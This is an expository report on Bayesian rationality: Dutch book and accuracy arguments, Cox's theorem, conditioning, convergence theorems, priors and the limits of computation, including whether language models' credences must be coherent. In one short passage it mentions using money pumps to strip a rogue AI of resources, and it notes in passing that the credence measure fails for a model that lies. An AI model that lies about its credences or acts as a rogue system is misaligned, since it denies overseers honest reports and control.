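The coherent pair does better by 0.005 whether or not it rains, so the woman can know before looking out of the window that her credences are less accurate than they could be. A graph shows why, with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0), which is the truth if it rains, to (0, 1), which is the truth if it doesn't. The woman's pair lies off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.55, 0.45). By Pythagoras' theorem, moving to that point brings her closer to every point on the line, including both ends.

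The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that the same holds for any incoherent credences, given certain conditions on how to measure accuracy. Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved it for a broad class of measures in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). For every incoherent set of credences in a finite list of events, some coherent set scores better however the events turn out. If a set is coherent, no other set scores at least as well in every case. Their proof generalizes the drawing. The coherent sets are exactly the weighted averages of the possible patterns of truth and falsehood. Each measure in the class has a corresponding kind of distance, and by that distance, moving from an incoherent set to the nearest coherent one brings a believer closer to every pattern.

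The argument depends heavily on which measures of accuracy the class contains. Predd and colleagues require the total score to be a sum of scores for the separate events, and each score to vary continuously with the credence. Their most important condition is that the measure be a proper scoring rule, meaning that a person always expects her best score from stating her real credence. The Brier score meets this condition. For example, someone whose credence is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if she states 0.6, and 0.2425 if she states 0.65.

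The argument fails if we measure plain distance instead of squared distance, because plain distance doesn't meet the condition. The woman's 0.6 and 0.5 would then score 0.9 if it rained and 1.1 if it didn't. The pair 0.55 and 0.45 would score the same, and no coherent pair would beat hers in both cases. But with plain distance, someone who knew that a bent coin had a 60% chance of landing heads would expect her best score from claiming to be certain of heads. Joyce argued in 2009 that a good measure can't have this result, because for any coherent set of credences there could be evidence that makes it the only right one. This is a good reason to prefer proper rules, although a sceptic about coherence might object that it favours coherent credences from the start.

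Mathematicians have since relaxed the other conditions. Richard Pettigrew and Michael Nielsen dropped the requirement that scores add up event by event. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, found a weaker condition that can replace the ban on jumps, and proved that nothing weaker will do. The assumption that each question has a fixed weight in the score has proved harder to relax. Benjamin Levinstein observes that the importance of a question can depend on how things turn out. A stranger's happiness, for example, will matter much more to someone who falls in love with her than to someone who never meets her. If the weights vary in this way, the measure is no longer proper and the argument fails.

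The argument also assumes that credences don't affect the events they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a mind-reader who controls whether some proposition is true. If you have a credence of 0.8 in it and 0.1 in its negation, he makes it true. If you have any other credences, he ensures that they are less accurate than those, so the most accurate pair available to you is incoherent. Real forecasts also sometimes influence what they forecast, as when a prediction that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their savings.

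### Cox's theorem

Richard Cox, an American physicist, tried in 1946 to derive the rules of probability without mentioning either bets or accuracy. He assumed that a person's confidence in one proposition given another is a real number, and he added two requirements:

1. Confidence in not-A depends only on confidence in A.
2. Confidence in "A and B" depends only on confidence in A and confidence in B given A.

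Cox assumed that how likely rain is should determine how likely it is not to rain. He also assumed that how likely rain is, and how likely wind is if it rains, should together determine how likely wind and rain are together. Ordinary probabilities meet the first requirement by subtraction from 1 and the second by multiplication. Cox further assumed that both dependences are smooth, in the sense that calculus can handle them. He concluded that anyone who meets these conditions has probabilities, possibly on a different scale. For example, a person who recorded the square of every probability, 0.36 for rain and 0.16 for no rain, would meet the conditions, because taking square roots restores 0.6 and 0.4.

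The proof relies on the fact that "A and B and C" means the same whether one first combines A with B or B with C, so the rule for combining numbers should give the same result either way. If F is that rule, then F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). The proof requires this equation to hold for all numbers x, y and z, but the meaning of "and" guarantees it only for numbers that are a believer's degrees of confidence in a suitable chain of propositions. If there are finitely many possibilities, there are only finitely many such numbers.

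In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern shows that the gap is real. He built a world with 12 possibilities and degrees of confidence that differ from ordinary probabilities by a tiny amount, δ, in a few places. They satisfy both requirements, and the rule F is perfectly smooth. The equation for grouping requires F(3/5, 5/19) to equal F(3/11, 11/19). In Halpern's world the first is (3 − δ)/19 and the second is 3/19, so no change of scale can turn these degrees of confidence into probabilities.

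The mathematician Jeff Paris had repaired the proof in 1994 by assuming, in effect, that the believer's degrees of confidence come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values. That requires infinitely many possibilities. Halpern remarks that finite cases are arguably the ones of most interest in AI, and a computer that stores each number with a fixed number of digits can't meet Paris's condition. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern later acknowledged that Cox had seen the need to assume the grouping equation for all numbers. Anyone who adds this assumption restores the theorem, but has to explain why a believer should obey the equation for numbers that match none of her beliefs. Others have looked for different premises, and *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) mentions a variation by Kevin Knuth and John Skilling that covers finite cases.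 For a finite believer, though, the accuracy argument is better supported than Cox's original one.

### Whether a language model falls under the rules

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person who contradicts herself is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her. A toaster, which has no coherent beliefs, is arational because the standard doesn't apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether the standard applies to a language model before asking how coherent the model is.

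Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model has beliefs depends on what its internal states are for. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't one. Developers first train a language model only to predict how text continues, a stage called pre-training. An internal state that misrepresents the world isn't defective at this stage if it helps predict the text. Hofweber and colleagues therefore conclude that such a model has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed picture of the world. There is also no reason for it to be coherent, since the internet is full of contradictions and a good model of the internet should reproduce them.

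Later training can change this. When developers reward a model for true answers, its internal states also take on the function of representing the world correctly, and Hofweber and colleagues think those states can then be beliefs. Connecting the model to a camera or training it on text selected for being true might have the same effect. Because the world contains no contradictions, a model meant to describe it should have none either. The accuracy argument then applies to the model's credences just as it does to a person's.

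For this they need a definition of a model's credence. They don't use the number that the model states. Instead, they ask it "Is it the case that p?" and look at the probabilities it gives to possible replies. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing gives one total, and adding up the ways of disagreeing gives another:

Cr(p) = agreement / (agreement + disagreement)

If a model assigns a total probability of 0.6 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, and the rest to evasions, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The definition doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, so a model can fail the test. The definition doesn't work for a model that lies, as Hofweber and colleagues admit.

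This account has weak points. Human raters reward answers they believe are true, and they are sometimes wrong. It is also hard to tell what a contradiction in a model's answers means. A model with both kinds of training is pushed both to be coherent and to copy incoherent text, so a contradiction could mean that it is being irrational or that it is imitating the text accurately. To separate these explanations, some of the same researchers trained a model from scratch on data with a known amount of inconsistency, and found that its probabilities reflected that amount.

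But much of the case for coherence doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs. The theorem of Predd and colleagues applies to lists of numbers, whoever or whatever produced them. A hospital that wants accurate estimates from a program has a reason to want coherent ones, because for any incoherent list, some other list would have been more accurate however things turned out. Coherence is therefore a standard for the program's answers, as sharpness is for a knife. Hofweber and colleagues ask the further question of whether the model itself ought to be coherent.

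Hofweber and colleagues held that conditioning, the rule for learning from evidence, did not yet apply even to models trained for truthfulness. Some arguments for conditioning resemble those for coherence, but they concern a believer who receives evidence. People get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from one another, and Hofweber and colleagues could find no clear counterpart in the language models of 2024. A developer can change a model's beliefs by training it further or editing it directly, but this change is imposed from outside, and the model isn't responding to a reason. The model's beliefs should still be coherent afterwards, however they were changed.

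They discuss changes to the model itself but not changes within a conversation. If a doctor tells a model that a test came back negative, its next estimate will usually be different, even though nobody has retrained it. They accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, so the doctor's message seems to count as evidence too. The believer would then be the model together with the text of one conversation, a combination this report will call an instance.

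### Goldstein's argument that incoherence is built in

If coherence is a fair demand on some language models, it matters whether they could meet it. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that they can't. He grants for the sake of argument that a model's probabilities for different replies fit together perfectly, but argues that a problem arises when the model has to pick one.

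Let A and B be events that can't both happen. Suppose a model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely they are, each of them coherent:

| | Probability of this hypothesis | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable reply | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
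| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Someone asks the model about A, B and "A or B" in three separate conversations, and it gives the most probable reply each time. Its replies for A and B are 30% and 40%, the figures from Hypothesis 1. Its reply for "A or B" is 30%, because the other two hypotheses both give that figure and have a combined probability of 0.6. Suppose it then bets at these odds on tickets that pay $100 if the event happens. It buys A for $30 and B for $40, and sells "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses instead, and her answers would be coherent. Models that pick their replies partly at random do even worse, since they may give conflicting answers to the same question.

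Goldstein makes the same case about choices. A model that is unsure which of several rankings to express can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, much as a majority of voters can. A trader could then charge it a small fee to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and repeat the cycle. Economists call this a money pump. Goldstein adds that people might use money pumps to strip a rogue AI of its resources.

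Of the three replies Goldstein considers, he takes most seriously the one that a model can see its earlier answers if all the questions come in one conversation. A capable model that had said 30% for A and 40% for B would then say 70% for "A or B". An instance of the model could therefore be coherent even if the underlying model is not. Goldstein accepts this, and infers that the instance may be a better candidate than the model for having beliefs and desires.

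Another reply is that the model may have coherent credences inside it, regardless of its outputs. Hofweber and colleagues hold a view close to this, and their measure uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" rather than the answer the model gives. Goldstein objects that beliefs combine with desires to produce actions, while a language model simply produces the words to which it assigns the highest probability. He concedes that a model could in principle develop something like beliefs and desires deep in its network, but thinks its outputs would still lack the coherence of rational action.

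The last reply is that the model might avoid incoherence, for instance by putting all of its probability on one number. Goldstein answers that training discourages this, because human text contains many different estimates and a good predictor has to spread its probability across them. That is plausible for pre-training. He treats later training as irrelevant to the argument, but it can reward a model for giving the averaged answer, and the model could then put nearly all its probability on "21%".

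A still simpler remedy is to have a program ask the model each question thousands of times, with random replies, and average them. In Goldstein's own example, the averages would be about 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. The incoherence comes from taking a single reply as the model's view. His argument doesn't show that the program and the model together must be incoherent. Goldstein could fairly say that the two together are not just a language model, but most people who worry about a forecasting system's coherence care about the whole system.

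Models do break the rules, as GPT-5 did on the election questions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that researchers have built Dutch books and money pumps against language models, and have also found that interventions can reduce such failures. The failures therefore look more like a tendency that developers can weaken than a fixed limit.

### What a coherent believer can get wrong

Repairing incoherent credences is harder than detecting them. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. Her credence in heads is rightly 0.7, but her credence in tails is 0.6. By the Brier score, some coherent pairs are certain to be more accurate than hers, but they all put heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, which goes against what she knows. The sensible repair is 0.7 and 0.3, but that pair is less accurate than her current one if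 the coin lands tails. The accuracy argument shows that something is wrong with her credences, but she needs her evidence to determine which one to change. Joyce and Pettigrew have argued that the pursuit of accuracy can also explain why credences should fit the evidence, though Meacham has raised doubts about their case.

Goals can also be consistent without being good. *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2025 study in which larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals.

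A conspiracy theorist can be coherent. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.99 that NASA staged the Moon landings and 0.01 that it didn't. He thinks that people capable of such a plot would have forged the photographs and coached the astronauts, so he expects to see the same evidence either way, and conditioning on it hardly changes his credences. By the converse theorem, nobody can make a Dutch book against him. No other credences are more accurate than his in every possible case, because if NASA did stage the landings, he is more accurate than almost everyone. His Brier score would then be 0.0002. Because the landings were real, his score is about 1.96, where the worst possible score is 2.

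His neighbour has a credence of 0.01 that NASA staged the landings and 0.97 that it didn't. These add up to 0.98 rather than 1, so she is incoherent, but her score is only 0.001. A bookmaker who knew nothing about the landings could take two cents from her by buying both tickets at her prices, but he would have to know that the astronauts went to the Moon to take 99 cents from the man.

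## What updating on evidence guarantees, and what depends on the starting point

A man who thinks NASA staged the Moon landings can condition on everything he sees and get almost no closer to the truth. Conditioning is still supposed to be the right way to learn, but the arguments for coherence don't establish this, because they concern a person's credences at a single moment. They don't rule out holding one coherent set of credences on Monday and a quite different one on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between.

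### Why condition on the evidence

The philosopher David Lewis extended the Dutch book to cover changes of mind, and Paul Teller published the argument in 1973. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 that tomorrow morning will be cloudy, and a credence of 0.6 that it will rain if it is. Conditioning would take her to 0.6 when she saw clouds, but she plans to move to 0.8 instead. A bookmaker who knows her plan offers her two deals the night before:

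- He buys from her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If the morning is clear, they cancel the sale and she returns the money.
- He sells her, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if the morning is cloudy.

Both deals are fair by her credences. If the morning is clear, they cancel the rain ticket and she loses 10 cents on the cloud ticket. If it is cloudy, she gains 10 cents on the cloud ticket, but she now thinks a rain ticket is worth 80 cents, so she buys hers back at that price and loses 20 cents on it. Either way she loses 10 cents overall. If she had planned to lower her credence in rain below 0.6, the bookmaker would have sold her the rain ticket and bought it back for less.

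The argument works only against someone who has a plan. A person who doesn't decide until that morning gives the bookmaker nothing to exploit in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the main arguments for conditioning all support planning to condition, but don't settle whether a person must carry out the plan. This gap matters less for a program with a fixed updating rule, because the rule is both its plan and the way it updates.

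A more serious worry is that the same style of argument also supports the Reflection Principle, by which people should defer now to the credences they expect to have later. Someone eating spaghetti tonight may be sure that in a year she will have forgotten what she ate, but that gives her no reason to doubt now that she is eating spaghetti. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* uses such counterexamples to ask whether we should reject all arguments of this kind, including Lewis's. It also disputes a test that Rachael Briggs proposed for separating the good arguments from the bad.

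Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, defended conditioning on grounds of accuracy instead of money. Suppose a doctor is deciding, before a mammogram, what credence in cancer to adopt if the result is positive. By her own credences, 9.2% of women who test positive have cancer. After a positive result, she expects a Brier penalty of 0.083 if she adopts 9.2%, 0.25 if she adopts 50%, and 0.585 if she adopts 80%. Under every proper scoring rule, adopting 9.2% minimizes her expected penalty, by the definition of "proper". The same reasoning applies to a negative result, and her choice for one result doesn't affect her score after the other, so her best overall plan is to condition on whichever result she gets.

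"Best" here means best by the doctor's own prior, and conditioning is also best by the Moon-landing sceptic's. Briggs and Richard Pettigrew later proved a result that doesn't rely on anyone's expectations. If someone plans to do something other than condition, some other prior and plan would have greater combined accuracy however things turned out. This doesn't count against the sceptic either, as long as he plans to condition.

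Greaves and Wallace's proof assumes that whatever a person learns is true, and that the things she might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every case. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, showed that without these assumptions a different rule does best. Suppose a friend tosses two coins out of sight. She will tell you if both land heads, or if only the first does, and otherwise she will keep quiet. She says, "The first landed heads." Conditioning on that sentence leaves a credence of 0.5 that the second coin also landed heads, but the right answer is 0, because she would have mentioned it. Schoenfield's rule is to condition on the fact that one has learned the sentence, which gives 0. A defender of ordinary conditioning can reply that this fact was part of the evidence all along. It is easy to overlook in practice, for instance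 when a program reads case notes and ignores what a doctor would have written down had she seen it.

### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Conditioning raises the credence in the evidence to 1, and a lot of evidence isn't that clear. In an example that Richard Jeffrey gave in 1965, a gambler knows that a horse called Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. She looks at a very cloudy sky and becomes more confident that the course will be muddy, though not certain. Jeffrey's rule tells her to keep her conditional credences as they were and to change only their weights:

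Cr_new(H) = Cr_old(H | E) × Cr_new(E) + Cr_old(H | not-E) × Cr_new(not-E)

Suppose she gives Mudrunner a 0.7 chance of winning on mud and 0.2 on dry ground, and seeing the sky raises her credence in mud from 0.3 to 0.8. Her credence in a win then rises from 0.35 to 0.60. If the sky had made her certain of mud, the rule would have given the same result as ordinary conditioning.

The rule takes the 0.8 as given and provides no way to work out how far a look at the sky should move her. Jonathan Weisberg found a further problem. Someone glances at a jelly bean that looks red, and her credence that it is red goes up. If she then learns that the lighting is deceptive, her credence should come down. Before the glance, though, she thought deceptive lighting equally likely whether the bean was red or not. Jeffrey's rule leaves both of those conditional credences unchanged, so after the glance she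 must still treat the lighting as irrelevant to the colour, and learning that it is deceptive can't lower her credence.

The accuracy argument doesn't extend neatly to uncertain evidence either. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed that, of the credences that fit her new evidence, a person should adopt the ones she expects to be most accurate. If accuracy is measured with the Brier score, this leads to a different rule from Jeffrey's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew later proved that the proposal doesn't yield Jeffrey's rule with any proper score that is a sum of scores for individual propositions. Philosophers have instead defended the rule with Dutch book arguments.

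### Convergence, if the prior leaves room for the truth

Many Bayesians hope that enough evidence will make the starting point unimportant. Joseph Doob proved the classic theorem of this kind in 1949, and Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, supplies a full proof. Let θ stand for a hypothesis about a repeatable process, such as the bias of a coin, and let X₁, X₂, … be the results of independent trials. If θ₀ is the true hypothesis and B is any range of hypotheses around it, however narrow, then with probability 1

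Cr(θ is in B | X₁, …, Xₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

This holds for every θ₀ except those in some set to which the believer's prior gives probability 0. That set can be very large. Someone who starts out certain that a coin has a bias of one third will never learn that it has any other bias, but the theorem still holds for her, because her prior gives all the other biases together probability 0. Miller replies that this is a complaint about badly chosen priors. When the unknown is a fixed, finite list of numbers, a prior spread smoothly over all their possible values limits failure to a negligible set of values, although the theorem can't show whether a particular value is in that set.

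Doob's theorem also requires different hypotheses to give different probabilities to the observations. The Moon-landing sceptic's theory of a perfect hoax fails this condition because it predicts the same photographs that a real landing would produce.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins asked when two believers will come to agree. Let P and Q be their priors over all possible sequences of observations. Suppose that P gives probability 0 only to events to which Q also gives probability 0, a condition called absolute continuity. Then with probability 1 according to Q,

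the largest value, over all events A, of |P(A | X₁, …, Xₙ) − Q(A | X₁, …, Xₙ)| → 0

Here A can be anything that the whole sequence of observations would settle. If Q describes the real process instead of a second person's opinion, the theorem implies that P's predictions become correct. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary. For example, a person who is certain that a coin is fair and another who is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time will never agree, because each gives probability 0 to the long-run frequency that the other expects.

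Subjective Bayesians, who accept any coherent prior, have used such theorems to answer the charge that their view makes science a matter of taste. But the theorem shows only that two such people must be certain they will agree in the long run. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) similarly argues that, on the usual Bayesian reading, the Blackwell–Dubins result concerns a Bayesian's beliefs and not reality.

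Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed a prior in 1964 that leaves room for an enormous range of truths. Its hypotheses are all the processes that a computer program could describe, and a process whose shortest program is k bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. No computer can calculate this prior exactly, but mathematicians can prove things about it. Suppose the observations are a string of 0s and 1s. Let μₜ be the true probability that digit t is a 1, given the digits before it, and let Mₜ be the probability that Solomonoff's prior leads to. If the shortest program for the true process has k bits, then the expected value of

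(M₁ − μ₁)² + (M₂ − μ₂)² + (M₃ − μ₃)² + …

is at most about k ln 2, as *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) explains, even though the sum never ends. The truth starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so the mixture of all hypotheses gives every string at least that fraction of its true probability. The predictor can therefore fall behind the truth by a factor of at most about 2ᵏ, and every bad prediction uses up part of that allowance.

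For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the bound on total squared error is about 693, so the average over a million digits is below 0.0007. If the program fixes every digit exactly, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit of about 1.4 wrong predictions per bit of program, or 1,400 in total. The guarantee requires that some program can compute the true probabilities. For a coin whose bias no program can compute, the program length k is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

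### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or 80% of the time, and gives each a prior of 0.5. If the coin is actually fair, neither hypothesis is true, which statisticians call misspecification.

A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.3 over 0.8 by 0.3/0.8, and a tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2. One of each multiplies them by 0.21/0.16, or about 1.31. If the odds start even, they are about 15 to 1 after 20 tosses with ten heads, and about 800,000 to 1 after 100 tosses with 50 heads. If the reasoner had started with a credence of 0.99 in 0.8, the odds after those 100 tosses would still be about 8,000 to 1 in favour of 0.3.

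Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly each hypothesis fits. It is the average, over what really happens, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability that the hypothesis assigns. For a fair coin and a hypothesis q, it is

0.5 × ln(0.5/q) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/(1 − q))

This is 0.087 nats for q = 0.3 and 0.223 nats for q = 0.8. On average, each toss adds the difference, 0.136, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.3. Robert Berk proved more generally in 1966 that, under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on whichever of the available hypotheses has the smallest divergence from the truth. In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz used the same measure to strengthen Doob's theorem. As *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) recounts, her version guarantees convergence to a particular truth if the prior gives positive probability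 to the set of hypotheses within any given divergence of it, however small, and a further technical condition holds.

The reasoner with two hypotheses is coherent and conditions perfectly, yet becomes almost certain of something false. She will pay 70 cents for every ticket that pays $1 on tails, losing an average of 20 cents per toss.

She also has a clue that something is wrong, because under her favoured hypothesis the chance of 50 or more heads in 100 tosses was only about 1 in 45,000. Conditioning doesn't use this clue. It only compares the hypotheses on her list with each other, and the other one fits even worse. To act on the clue, she has to go beyond conditioning and ask whether her list is too short.

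If two false hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the posterior may never settle. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), a paper on AI safety, proves this for a fair coin and two hypotheses that put the probability of heads equally far below and above 0.5, such as 0.3 and 0.7. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, so a surplus of 100 heads, which is not unusual after 10,000 tosses, would make those odds more than 10³⁶ to 1. Later there will be a surplus of tails and the reasoner will be just as certain of 0.3, and these swings will continue for as long as the coin is tossed.

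Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that misspecification can do harm even when a good hypothesis is on the list. Their reasoner fitted curves to data and wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. The list included the curve that predicted best, but over a long stretch of data the posterior favoured needlessly complicated curves that predicted worse. They proposed slowing the updating by raising the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power below 1. They called this power the learning rate and chose it by how well the resulting predictions did. This helped with the curves, but it wouldn't help with the coin, because a slower reasoner would still become certain of 0.3 after more flips.

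Conditioning can't give the coin reasoner the new hypothesis it needs, because it only moves credence among hypotheses that already have some. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn suggest that when a new hypothesis is added, the old ones should keep their credences in the same ratio to each other. If the odds between 0.3 and 0.8 are 15 to 1 when the reasoner thinks of 0.5, the odds among 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 become 15 to 1 to x. The rule doesn't determine x, so adding a hypothesis means choosing part of a prior again.

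### Where a prior could come from

Suppose someone has seen 100 ravens, all of them black. Coherence and conditioning don't determine whether she should expect the next one to be black. Depending on her prior, each black raven she sees can make another black one more likely, make no difference, or even make a white one more likely. Subjective Bayesians allow all of these priors. Some compare their theory to logic, which can be used to show that premises are inconsistent but not to choose the premises.

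Objective Bayesians want further rules to exclude biased priors. Their best-known proposal is the principle of indifference, which requires equal credences in possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. But people can divide up the possibilities in more than one way. Suppose we know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the sides are under 2 centimetres is 1/3. But the area is between 1 and 16 square centimetres, and if every area is equally likely, the probability is 3/15, or 1/5. Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes proposed looking for a prior that doesn't depend on the units. Such a prior treats every doubling alike, so 1 to 2 centimetres is as likely as 2 to 4, and the answer is 1/2 whether one measures the side or the area. This works for squares, but not every problem has a symmetry of this kind.

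Two priors can both be "indifferent" even though only one lets an observer learn from experience. Suppose she has seen 100 ravens, all black. If her prior made all sequences of black and non-black ravens equally likely, her credence that the next is black is still 1/2, because half of the sequences that begin with 100 black ravens continue with another. If it made all proportions of black ravens equally likely, her credence should be 101/102.

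The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, generalize the pessimistic half of this example. Averaged evenly over all the ways the unseen cases could turn out, every learning method does equally well on them, including one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern. The even average is itself a peculiar prior, because it amounts to being sure that the past is no guide to the future. The theorems therefore don't show that all methods are equally good in our world, but they do mean that anyone who claims a learning method works has to assume something about the world.

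Nelson Goodman found a version of the problem that simplicity doesn't obviously solve. Call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" gave the same probability to everything we have seen, so conditioning has not changed the odds between them. Our confidence that emeralds examined after that date will be green therefore comes from the prior. Simplicity doesn't clearly favor "green", because although we need a date to define "grue", someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, green otherwise) would need one to define "green".

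Solomonoff's prior has the same difficulty in a precise form. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in command for grue would give grue hypotheses more weight. The usual reply is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. A program in one language can run in another through a translator, so changing the language adds at most the translator's length to k. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, even terrible choices of language succeed in the end. But this limit may not help in practice, because a translator can be arbitrarily long. A million-bit translator would raise the bound on total squared error by about 693,000.

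Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this reply conflicts with another, that machines can approximate the prior even though they can't calculate it. Solomonoff priors for different languages converge as data accumulate, but Neth shows that computable approximations to them don't always do so. A real machine would have to use an approximation, so the choice of language might never stop affecting its predictions.

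### Being sure of success

The convergence theorems have also led to a charge of arrogance, made in Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013). Belot imagines an agent who sees an infinite string of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and has to judge whether the whole string repeats periodically. No finite stretch can settle this. Call the agent open-minded if, whatever digits she has seen so far, some continuations would bring her credence in "periodic" to at least 0.5 and others would bring it below 0.5. We can then build a string that makes her change her mind forever. We show her a repeating pattern until her credence reaches 0.5, then irregular digits until it drops below, then a new pattern, and so on.

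Strings that defeat an open-minded agent are also typical, in a topological sense that doesn't depend on probabilities. Yet her own prior assigns probability 0 to meeting one. Belot accepts that non-Bayesian methods fail on this problem too, but he objects that a Bayesian isn't allowed to admit she might fail. A Bayesian weather forecaster is likewise certain that her predictions of snow will match the frequencies in the long run, but they never would if it snowed exactly when she thought it less likely than not.

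One response is to weaken the rules of probability. The theorems rely on countable additivity, which extends the third rule to infinite lists of exclusive possibilities. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that Bayesians who reject this extension are free to doubt that they will converge. Critics answer that they can then also become certain of a false hypothesis, which seems a serious drawback for a proposal meant to make them more modest. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, instead examines how common the difficulty is. For several classes of problems, convergence is typical in the topological sense as well, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it isn't.

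These replies don't change the practical point for someone assessing a machine. If a Bayesian program reports that it is certain to reach the truth eventually, that certainty follows from the way its prior works, and the program would report the same thing even if its prior were hopeless.

### What the standard promises a machine

How long the evidence takes to overcome a bad prior depends on how much the rival hypothesis's predictions differ from those of the true one. Suppose a coin is fair, but a machine gives that hypothesis a prior of one in a million and puts the rest on a 30% chance of heads. The true hypothesis starts behind by the natural logarithm of a million, or about 13.8 nats, and gains 0.087 nats per toss on average, so it draws level after about 160 tosses. If the rival is a 49% chance of heads, the average gain is only 0.0002 nats per toss, and drawing level takes about 69,000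 tosses. The true hypothesis never draws level if the rival makes the same predictions or if its own prior is exactly 0.

In a simple problem like this one, the formal standard guarantees that a machine's credences will approach the truth if the truth is among its hypotheses, starts with some credence, and predicts something that its rivals don't. Harder problems require further conditions. David Freedman proved in 1963 that when a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, some priors that give credence to every neighbourhood of the truth still lead a believer to near certainty in something false. All these conditions concern how the machine's hypotheses relate to the world, so a developer can't verify them by checking that the machine is coherent and updates correctly. But she can compare its predictions with what happens, which within a hundred tosses would have exposed the reasoner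 who was sure of 0.3.

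## What can be asked of a reasoner with limited computation

The reasoner who became certain that a fair coin was biased had only two hypotheses to track, and conditioning took her one multiplication per toss. A machine that reasons about patients or software has far more to track, and it has to answer while the answer is still useful. The formal standard specifies which credences a believer should have, but not how she could work them out in the time available.

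### Why no machine meets the ideal

The second rule of probability requires a credence of 1 in whatever is true in every possibility, including every truth of mathematics. It therefore requires logical omniscience, which is certainty of every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A coherent believer can't be less sure of a claim than of a statement that implies it. If the claim about the digit is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so she must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, her credence must be 0. The rules therefore don't allow a credence of 10%, which would be sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit.

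Garrabrant and colleagues describe two ways a person can be unsure what a computer will print. She may not know the input because a hidden coin toss decided it, in which case thinking harder won't tell her the output. Or she may know the program and the input but not have had time to work through them, in which case she only needs to think. Bayes' theorem handles the first kind of uncertainty but not the second, where she has nothing left to observe and condition on. Yet mathematicians weigh evidence for unproved claims all the time. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they couldn't use probability theory to work out by how much.

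Even if a machine doesn't have to do mathematics, and only has to condition correctly on facts about the world, the computation can be too slow. Thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion combinations of answers, and 300 have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programmers avoid listing them all by using a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts directly influence which others. The machine then has to store only a few numbers for each fact, but calculating with those numbers can still be very slow. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also quickly solve a huge class of difficult problems in scheduling, packing and logic.

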